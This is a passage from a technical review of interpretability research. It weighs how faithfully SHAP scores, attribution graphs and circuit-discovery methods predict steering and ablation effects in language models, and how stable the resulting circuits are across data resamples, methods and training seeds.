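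The ten draws come from one pool of 116 features, so they are not independent replications. Any two share between three and four features on average, and the ten together cover about 99 of the 116. The reported 95% interval for the linear average, 0.149 to 0.382, describes how much the average depends on the draws. More draws would narrow it without adding any features from outside the pool. Treating the 116 features as a sample from a larger population gives a wider interval of about 0.06 to 0.41 around +0.241.

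Even the full-pool coefficients are small. For normally distributed scores, a ρ of 0.256 means SHAP ranks about 59% of feature pairs in the same order as the measured effects, compared with 50% for random scores.

The 20 features with the largest SHAP scores gave higher coefficients than the full pool, +0.356 for the linear probe and +0.471 for the MLP. Xie and Al-Moubayed had warned that this selection lowers SHAP's ρ, but with only 20 features, chance could easily hide such a reduction. The 20 features with the highest positive scores from the MLP gave an even higher coefficient, +0.771, with an uncorrected p of 0.0001. The same selection from the linear probe gave only +0.158, so the MLP result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

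### Correcting for multiple comparisons

The first draw produced 22 tests across the two probes, two kinds of intervention and several attribution methods. One had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce if no attribution method worked. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

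pᵢ ≤ 0.05 × i/m

Every test up to that rank passes. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the passing tests at 5% or less. Papers often report a q-value for each test, which passes if its q-value is below 0.05.

Across the ten draws, none of the 80 tests for the linear probe passed, and none of the 70 for the MLP did. The tests were too weak to detect a relation of the size found in the full pool, so these results don't mean that the attribution scores are unrelated to the effects. To be the only one of the 80 to pass, a test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less, which with 20 features requires a ρ of about 0.7. If the true ρ were 0.24, a single draw would reach even an uncorrected p of 0.05 only about 15% of the time.

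With all 116 features and last-token steering, SHAP's importance ρ passed for both the linear probe (q = 0.011) and the MLP (q = 0.009). With all-token steering, it passed for the linear probe (q = 0.019) but not for the MLP (q = 0.126). Xie and Al-Moubayed attribute the difference to the mismatch in tokens, which is plausible, although gradient times input hardly changed on the MLP, from 0.195 to 0.197. They don't report a test of the difference between the two kinds of steering.

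They report that four of the eight last-token tests for the linear probe passed, but three of those four are the same test. They computed Integrated Gradients and gradient times input relative to the same background average as SHAP, and a linear probe's gradient equals its weights at every input. Both methods therefore reduce to the SHAP formula above, wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), and the computed scores differed by less than one part in 100,000. Counting the three methods once leaves four distinct tests, of which SHAP's importance ρ and the directional ρ of the probe's weights passed. Repeating the same p-value three times happens to leave its q-value unchanged here, but the three passes are still only one piece of evidence. The discussion in their paper correctly counts two passes out of four.

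### Why averaged SHAP scores lose their sign

Directional faithfulness produced a different pattern. The table shows the last-token results for all 116 features.

| Score | Importance ρ | Directional ρ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | +0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights, linear probe | +0.096 | +0.410 |
| SHAP, MLP | +0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, MLP | +0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input, MLP | +0.197 | −0.031 |

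The linear probe's weights had the highest ρ in the table, and they require no attribution method. They predicted whether steering a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful" but hardly predicted the size of the effect. SHAP scores predicted the size but hardly predicted the direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction are separate properties and need separate tests.

For SHAP on the linear probe, the failure to predict direction follows from how they averaged the scores. The average score of feature j is

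Φⱼ = wⱼ × (average xⱼ in the evaluation reviews − μⱼ)

The evaluation and background reviews come from random parts of the same dataset, so a feature's average activations in the two sets differ only by chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.5 and average activations of 0.21 in the evaluation reviews and 0.20 in the background has a score of +0.005. Another random background might have an average of 0.22, which would make the score −0.005. The positive weight means that the feature indicates a positive review, but the sign of Φⱼ depends on which 100 reviews are in the background.

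We should therefore expect a directional ρ near zero, even if the probe's weights matched GPT-2 perfectly. If we measured activations from zero instead, each feature's average score would be wⱼ times its average activation, and this score would always have the sign of the weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided a zero baseline because it gives every inactive feature a score of zero on gradient times input. Because features interact in the MLP probe, its average scores are less dominated by chance, but they must also add up to nearly zero when the two samples have similar average outputs.

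The same formula raises doubts about the importance result. Chance differences between two averages tend to be larger for features whose activations vary more. Xie and Al-Moubayed also steered strongly activating features by larger amounts. Both lists may therefore rank such features higher, which could produce part of the +0.256 even if the probe's weights contained no information about GPT-2. They tried steering every feature by the same amount, which would remove this link, but report the result only for the first draw of 20, where ρ was −0.114 instead of −0.083.

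The results for the weights avoid the problem with averaging, and they show that a score can predict direction much better than size. Guo and colleagues' finding that probes predicted the direction of ablation effects worse than chance does not necessarily contradict this. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as an error, and their probes predicted no change whenever a feature was inactive at the last token. The low accuracy therefore reflects missing predictions as well as wrong directions.

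Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied two Gemma 3 models answering multiple-choice questions. They chose features that predicted wrong answers, after filtering out those that seemed to follow the prompt format or the answer letters. Editing these features on the tokens of the question or the answer options changed the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer more than editing random active features did. However, the direction of the change varied with the prompt format, answer order and steering method, and few answers changed from wrong to right. Such a feature may be worth investigating, but a developer could not rely on editing it to correct errors.

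### Agreement between attribution methods

On the MLP, the three attribution methods can give different scores because the gradient depends on the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that the methods' importance scores agreed moderately to strongly, with ρ of 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between gradient times input and SHAP. But these scores correlated with steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28.

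As in the attention dispute, agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. All three methods here explain the same probe and start from the same average activations, so they could agree perfectly even if GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe.

The size of each feature's weights in the MLP's first layer had almost no correlation with the three methods' scores (at most 0.04) or with the steering effects (−0.011). Later weights can cancel large first-layer weights, so this measure describes even the probe poorly.

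### Scores for single sentences and inactive features

Averaging over 2,000 reviews could also hide accurate explanations of single sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore compared local SHAP scores, computed for one sentence, with the global averages. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores. They then ablated each feature and computed ρ between each set of scores and the ablation effects on that sentence.

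Local scores did much better on importance than the linear probe, with an average ρ of +0.414 against −0.269. But many features with large global scores are inactive in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Local scores depend on whether a feature is active, so they can get a higher ρ even if they rank the active features badly.

Here is an example with two active features, A and B, and two inactive ones, C and D.

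| Feature | Effect of ablation | Size of local score | Size of global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 3 |

Across all four features, ρ is 0.78 for the local scores and −0.74 for the global scores. But only the global scores rank A and B correctly.

To remove this confound, Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison using only the active features in each sentence.

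| Probe and measure | Local, all | Global, all | Local, active | Global, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, importance | +0.414 | −0.269 | +0.202 | +0.285 |
| MLP, importance | +0.345 | −0.223 | +0.077 | +0.371 |
| Linear, direction | +0.135 | −0.158 | +0.144 | −0.311 |
| MLP, direction | +0.102 | −0.239 | +0.094 | −0.438 |

The local advantage in importance disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the MLP. Choosing features with a large score on either list may also have contributed to the original gap, because this selection pushes the correlation between the two lists towards negative values.

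Differences in the share of active features explained only 2% of the variation in the local advantage between sentences for the linear probe and 8% for the MLP. This does not rule out this explanation, because a confound that affects every sentence about equally can create a large average gap with little variation between sentences. Local scores did retain some information beyond activity. After controlling for how strongly each feature was active, their partial ρ with the effects was +0.18 for the linear probe and +0.15 for the MLP.

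Local scores still predicted direction better than global scores when the comparison was restricted to active features, and the gap grew. For the linear probe, much of this advantage follows from the formulas. An active feature's activation usually exceeds its average, so φⱼ usually has the same sign as the weight, while the sign of Φⱼ is mostly chance. Local scores therefore recover information that the weights already contain. They still predicted direction poorly, with ρ between 0.09 and 0.14. Most of the gap comes from the strongly negative ρ values for the global scores.

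Those negative values may come from the particular background sample. Every sentence uses the same list of global scores, so if chance gave many important features the wrong sign, the error would recur across all 100 sentences. The reported p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁴ for the directional gaps, don't account for this because they were calculated with each sentence as a separate observation. Recomputing the global scores with several background samples would test for it.

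### Minimal pairs as known ground truth

A low ρ could mean that the attribution is poor or that the experiment can't detect good attribution. To distinguish these, Xie and Al-Moubayed made minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one known change in sentiment. For deletions, they removed the only sentiment word, which might turn "a wonderful film about two brothers" into "a film about two brothers". For insertions, they added a clause such as "it was awful" to a sentence without sentiment words.

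They first checked that GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction. It did in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the readout did better than chance but missed many of the edits. They then used AUROC (the same measure as the AUC above) to test whether attribution scores could separate the features whose activations had changed from randomly chosen ones. They also ablated each feature in the edited sentence and correlated its attribution scores with how much of the edit's effect it accounted for. The table gives AUROC, then this correlation (ρ).

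| Score | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP | 0.520 / 0.254 | 0.792 / 0.536 |
| Global SHAP | 0.509 / 0.163 | 0.792 / 0.458 |
| Probe weights | 0.503 / −0.099 | 0.610 / 0.167 |

The insertion results show that the experiment can detect a much stronger relation than the 0.256 found in ordinary reviews, at least for these sentences. For deletions, the AUROC is 0.520, barely better than guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution identifies the presence of a feature's influence more reliably than its absence. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

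The position of the edits could also explain the gap. The SHAP scores describe the last token, which is the one the probe reads. An inserted clause puts the sentiment word just before the final full stop, whereas a deleted word may have been much earlier in the sentence, so insertions could be easier because they are closer to that token. Reversing each insertion pair, so that the longer sentence is the original, would separate the two explanations because it produces a deletion at the same position.

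Global SHAP matched local SHAP's AUROC of 0.792 even though its scores are the same for every sentence. Recovering the changed features therefore didn't require sentence-specific explanations. The inserted clauses all have the same form, so they may activate many of the same features, and a fixed ranking that places those features high would do well on all of the clauses.

### Attribution graphs and ablation effects

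Anthropic's attribution graphs also explain a substitute for the language model, but this substitute imitates the model's internal computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE, but its features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

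A local replacement model is built to explain a particular prompt. It keeps the attention patterns from the original run and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these corrections, called error nodes, make the replacement reproduce the original exactly on that prompt. But an exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the two models respond alike to an edit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes between reconstructing an MLP's output accurately and replacing the whole original model, including under perturbation.

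The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. To measure influence over longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale the incoming edges of each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence matrix is

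B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an output gets 75% of its input from feature 1 and 25% from feature 2, and feature 2 gets all its input from feature 1. The influence of feature 1 on the output is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 1, although its direct edge is only 0.75.

Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with ablation in the original model on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. The average ρ between influence and the size of this change was 0.72. For effects on the model's output, they used Pearson correlations of logarithms. Influence predicted these ablation effects best, followed by direct edges and then the features' activations.

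The 0.72 is much higher than SHAP's 0.256. Part of the difference probably comes from the stand-in, since a transcoder is trained to reproduce the model's MLP outputs, whereas a sentiment probe is trained to reproduce people's labels. But the graph test was also easier. Both models used the same fixed attention patterns, so any effect a feature would have by changing those patterns could not cause disagreement. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the experiment is almost guaranteed to confirm direct effects between features, so it mainly tests whether the graph predicts indirect ones. The graphs also leave out features that were inactive on the prompt, even though an ablation could activate them.

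Influence has no sign, so the 0.72 correlation measures only importance faithfulness. It also doesn't show that the replacement model stays accurate over many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement and original models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the disagreement grew considerably in later layers.

*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test in FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model. The paper compared influence with ablation effects for the 870 ordered pairs among 30 features in each graph. It reported agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found, though its ablation test was not identical to theirs.

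Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much a graph can miss by including only active features. The study used SAEs that keep a fixed number of features with the highest encoder scores and set the rest to zero. Across five pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection of features in 74% to 89% of cases. An ordinary graph predicts no effect on a feature that enters the selection, and it keeps a feature that drops out.

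Li's correction predicts how every encoder score will change and then selects the top features again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, the correction lowered the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

More accurate feature predictions did not lead to more accurate predictions of the model's output. When Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form, the average error was 0.146 logits for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the corrected one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change than actually occurred in the model's activation. In the real model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess, but the inserted activations kept the old reconstruction error,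 so the excess remained.

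## Circuit scores recomputed on resampled data

The effect of patching a component depends on the input, so intervention scores change when they are measured on different inputs. This limits how well any attribution method can correlate with them. The comparisons so far treated the scores as a fixed reference. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation and traced how it affects the circuits researchers build from the scores.

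### Variation in exact effects

Méloux and colleagues scored edges by activation patching. Repeating the measurement on the same original and corrupted inputs gives the same number, so these exact effects vary only with the choice of inputs. The team therefore treats an edge's effect as a random variable. Researchers who study circuits try to estimate its average over all of a task's inputs.

To compare variation between large and small effects, they use the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean:

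CV = σ / |μ|

If patching an edge changes the readout by 3, 1, 3 and 1 on four inputs, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5. If the changes are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and the CV is 2.

The standard deviation of the exact effects was often close to half their mean (a CV of about 0.5). For attribution patching estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. To save compute, Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, on the names and years tasks, so their results for larger models come from gradient estimates.

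They attribute the higher CV of the estimates to approximation noise. But independent noise would have raised the standard deviation, and the estimates generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. The CV rose because the mean fell proportionally more than the standard deviation did. This pattern fits the systematic underestimates that Kramár and colleagues found in attention better than it fits random error.

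A CV of 0.5 affects rankings based on single inputs much more than rankings based on averages. Suppose two edges have mean effects of 1 and 1.1, each with a CV of 0.5, and their effects vary independently and normally. Their order is wrong about 45% of the time on a single input and 9% of the time when averaged over 100 inputs. If the mean effects are 1 and 2, the order is wrong 19% of the time on one input and almost never over 100. Averaged scores can therefore rank clearly different edges reliably but still misorder edges with similar effects.

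Some of the variation may also come from real differences between kinds of input. In the first example above, the effect could be exactly 3 for one sentence template and exactly 1 for another. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on which GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. An average over both groups depends on how many sentences of each template the dataset contains, and it may describe neither group well.

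How much circuits overlap across examples also depends on the size of their components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for single examples from five language models on six tasks. With attention heads and whole MLPs as components, a median of 88.6% of the components in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. With single neurons, the median was 3.9%.

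### Overlap between resampled circuits

To get from scores to a circuit, researchers average each edge's score over a dataset and keep the edges with the largest averages. Méloux and colleagues repeated this procedure on different datasets and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have a J of 8/12 = 0.67. If they share five, J is 5/15 = 0.33. In general, two circuits of equal size share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges.

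They made 100 bootstrap resamples of the original dataset, generated new datasets for the same task, and paraphrased the prompts. They computed the scores with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and original inputs. The average J was 0.561 for bootstrap resampling, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. At these values, two circuits of equal size would share 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges.

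The table gives the average J for each model and task. It also gives the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task and model | J, bootstrap | J, new datasets | J, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap / new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
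| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| Verbs, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| Verbs, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 / 0.06 |

The paraphrase average leaves out the verb task. Over the five rows with all three results, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrap resampling and 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two, a wider gap than in the averages over all available rows.

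Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This is hard to accept, because new datasets also contain sampling noise. Bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate the variation between fresh datasets of the same size, so resampled and new datasets should give similar circuit overlaps. More likely, the original and new datasets differ in some other way, such as their size. The errors on the names task also suggest this. Circuits from the resampled data disagreed with Llama-3.2-1B on 66% of inputs, while circuits from the new datasets disagreed on only 15%.

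Several of these circuits reproduce the model's behavior poorly. A circuit that gives a different answer from the model on 80% of inputs isn't a good explanation of the model, so its instability is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable. The result for GPT-2 small on the names task is more informative, because those circuits had an error of only 0.11 and still had an average J of 0.67. The perfect stability on the verb task is less impressive because EAP-IG kept only one edge there.

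### Stable top edges in an unstable circuit

A circuit can change a lot between datasets even if its most important edges don't. Suppose ten edges have average scores near 10, forty have scores near 1, and the circuit keeps the 20 highest. The ten large edges are in every circuit, and small differences between datasets decide which ten of the other forty join them. Two such circuits share about 12.5 of their 27.5 distinct edges, so J is about 0.45. If the order within each group is random, ρ between the two sets of scores averages 0.48, even though both sets have the same top ten edges.

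Because selection uses a cutoff, a small difference in score can determine whether an edge is in the circuit. Many algorithms also delete any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output, so when one edge falls just below the cutoff, others that depended on it may be removed too.

Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the years task by varying the data and several settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 231 in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30%. They report that seven edges appeared in over 80% of the circuits, but their list of frequencies has only four above that level. The most frequent edge, from MLP 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

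Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether it matters that a circuit's edges change when the data is resampled. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers used activation patching to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three independent datasets for each of five conditions (words from four frequency ranges and a mixed control). In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same condition. But the circuits did almost equally well on one another's data, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

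Between 57% and 82% of the edges found in all five conditions appeared in all three repeats, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition. Some of this difference comes from how the edges were sorted, because an edge has to be selected often to appear in all five conditions. The performance tests are stronger evidence. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

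In the largest model, however, the most stable edges, those common to all five conditions, recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. The computation apparently also depends on some of the less stable edges, but which ones can vary.

### Changing the estimator and the corruption

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared seven combinations of gradient estimate, averaging rule and replacement activation, and measured each circuit's overlap with the median of the seven. On the names task, one circuit's overlap with the median was only 0.071. These two circuits have six and nine edges, so they must share one of 14 distinct edges. Yet they disagree with the model at the same rate, each on 69% of inputs.

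The years task gives better evidence. There, a circuit of 28 edges and one of ten share only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but their errors are 0.19 and 0.20. The researcher's choice of method therefore changed most of the circuit but hardly affected how well it reproduced the model.

The lowest overlap between two Llama circuits is J = 0.016, for Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, where one circuit has seven edges and the other has 448. This value equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contains the smaller one. J can't exceed the ratio of the smaller circuit's size to the larger's, so a low value may reflect a different cutoff rather than a different order of edges.

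Other gradient methods also give different scores to the same components. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP, which modifies the gradient rules, and found an average ρ of 0.36 between their component scores on the same example. The two methods' circuits for one task had a J of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a J of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

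Wu and colleagues traced part of the instability to a weakness in EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Suppose the input moves from corrupted to original in two steps. Edge A's activation rises by 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and doesn't change in the second, where the gradient is 0, so it contributes 6. Edge B's activation rises by 2 in each step with a gradient of 1, so it contributes 4. EAP-IG gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 4, which reverses their order. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change within each step and gets 6 and 4. Across datasets of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, so a better estimator can remove some of the variation.

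The strength of the corruption also changed the circuit. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. Such changes need not be errors, because different rankings of edges can each be correct for their own corruption strength. For example, patching one edge might have an effect of 1 − e^(−a) at corruption strength a, and patching another an effect of 0.6a. The first edge then has the larger effect at a = 0.1 (0.095 against 0.06), and the second has the larger effect at a = 2 (1.2 against 0.86).

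### Ablation choices and circuit faithfulness

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the measured quality of a fixed circuit depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They listed six choices, including whether to ablate components or edges, what to replace them with, and at which tokens. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

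Their main example was the hand-built circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had replaced the heads outside the circuit with average activations and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the median score was well over 100%, so the gap was typically larger in the circuit than in the full model. The score fell when they used activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token.

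The scores also depended heavily on how they were averaged. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. The circuit recovers 100% of the average gap, but it recovers 90% on the first prompt and 500% on the second, which average to 295%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts and concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues later showed that such extreme scores mostly occur where the full model's own gap is close to zero. The circuit's output may still be close to the model's on these prompts, as on the second prompt above, where the gaps differ by only 0.4.

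Miller and colleagues also studied small transformers whose weights come from a known program, so the correct circuit should be known. In one, an attention head uses an edge only for information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but patching from another input preserves it, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and searched for it by patching, and their algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used patching for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. They concluded that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation.

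Later studies confirmed this sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing code documentation, found by patching from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, a 512-edge circuit had an accuracy of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.00 in Llama-3.2-3B. The effect is sometimes smaller. In protein models, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that the choice of corrupted input changed the circuit's size more than it changed the underlying mechanism. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with four kinds of ablation. The AUC ranged from 0.603 to 0.753 for single removals, but only from 0.941 to 0.974 for their own method.

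In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together for GPT-2 small on the names task, including the ablation, the corruption and the evaluation metric. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Mahale then summarized each circuit in a short statement, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, but 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still differed on the layers. The method affected the statements far more than the choice of prompts, which had almost no influence.

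### Noise or several valid circuits

Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. The four-word model from the section on removing words is an example of non-identifiability. Its output includes 4 points if at least one of A and B is present, so A, C and D reproduce the full output of 7, and so do B, C and D. These two explanations have a J of 0.5, and collecting more data would not help choose between them. Méloux and colleagues say that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because some of the variation may come from small samples or poor estimates.

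More data helps in some cases. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits for each image class from batches of 8 to 128 images, and the average J rose steadily with batch size. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of non-identifiability. It studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to check every possible circuit, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour.

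For language models the question is less settled. Makou and colleagues argue that discovery algorithms sample from a set of interchangeable circuits. Mahale disputes this for GPT-2 small. Pairs of Mahale's circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. About a third of these circuits have ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right only 51% of the time, so many were close to guessing and had little shared behaviour to detect. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the most accurate sizes, but those circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on up to 92% of examples. Makou and colleagues report similar agreement, 83–93%, for all but their smallest model. Both results are compatible with circuits that usually give the same answer but make their few mistakes on different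 prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average J is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. At J = 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. Of the eight bootstrap results in the table, only the one-edge circuit meets this standard. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) came close, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 in four models, but it used only three datasets for each.

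The threshold makes sense for a claim about particular edges, but it needs a baseline for circuit size, since two random circuits that each kept 89% of a model's edges would also reach 0.8. The threshold is too strict for some other purposes. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the two resampled circuits for one task had a J of 0.58, and those for another had 0.77. But the steering vectors built from each pair were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, because each vector averages over many features.

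Another option is to report only the edges that survive resampling. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun a discovery algorithm on many random subsets of the data. They include a component if more than a fraction τ of the runs select it, exclude it if more than τ leave it out, and otherwise make no decision. With high confidence, the decisions they do make would survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

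r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

and p is the probability of dropping each example from a subset. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. In GPT-2 small, this procedure gave circuits with up to 80% fewer edges and equal or higher accuracy. But the guarantee covers only a handful of changed examples, so it doesn't establish that an entirely new dataset would give the same circuit.

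## Models retrained from different random seeds

Retraining from a different seed changes the model, unlike resampling, which changes the data used to score a fixed model. The training seed sets the model's initial weights, the order in which it sees the training data and any other random choices in training. Two models trained from different seeds can be equally accurate and still receive different attributions. The difference is evidence against the attribution method only if both models use their inputs in the same way.

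### An example with two near copies

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are near copies, such as a person's height as measured by two nurses, and x₃ is unrelated to them. Training from two seeds gives the models

P = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2.5x₃

Q = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2.5x₃

The two models' predictions differ by 2(x₁ − x₂), which is close to zero for everyone in the data, so the models are about equally accurate. The table gives gradient-times-input scores for the input (1, 1, 1). Because both models are linear, these scores equal the effects of setting each feature to zero.

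| Feature | Attribution and effect in P | Attribution and effect in Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x₃ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Within each model, the rank correlation ρ between attribution and intervention scores is 1. Between the two models, ρ is −1 for both attribution scores and intervention scores, so the attributions differ because the models themselves differ.

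This suggests making three comparisons: attribution with intervention inside each model, interventions across models, and attributions across models.

| Attribution and intervention, same model | Interventions across models | Attributions across models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The models use the features differently, and the attributions are faithful to each |
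| Low | High | Low | The models are alike, and the attributions are noisy |
| Low | Low | High | The attributions depend on something the models share, such as the data |

Comparing only attributions across models can't separate the first two cases. If the attribution errors in the two models are independent, then roughly

ρ(a_P, a_Q) ≈ ρ(a_P, s_P) × ρ(s_P, s_Q) × ρ(a_Q, s_Q)

where a and s are attribution and intervention scores. Two models with identical intervention rankings, each explained with a ρ of 0.8, would have attributions that correlate at only about 0.64.

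P and Q give clearly different outputs only for inputs like x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which describe a person with two different heights. Removing both copies together lowers the output of either model by 4. Someone who plans to change one measurement without the other needs to know which model they have, but the difference hardly matters to someone who only applies the models to ordinary people.

### The impossibility theorem

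Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. Let φⱼ(f) be the overall importance of feature j in model f, for example its average absolute SHAP score. They define three properties of a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** it is the same ranking for every model f that the training procedure can produce.
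- **Complete:** it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the "Rashomon property", which holds if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model scores j higher and another scores k higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

The proof is short. A complete ranking must order j and k, so suppose it places j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it places j above k for every model, including one in which k has the higher score. A faithful ranking would place k above j for that model, so this ranking cannot be faithful. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

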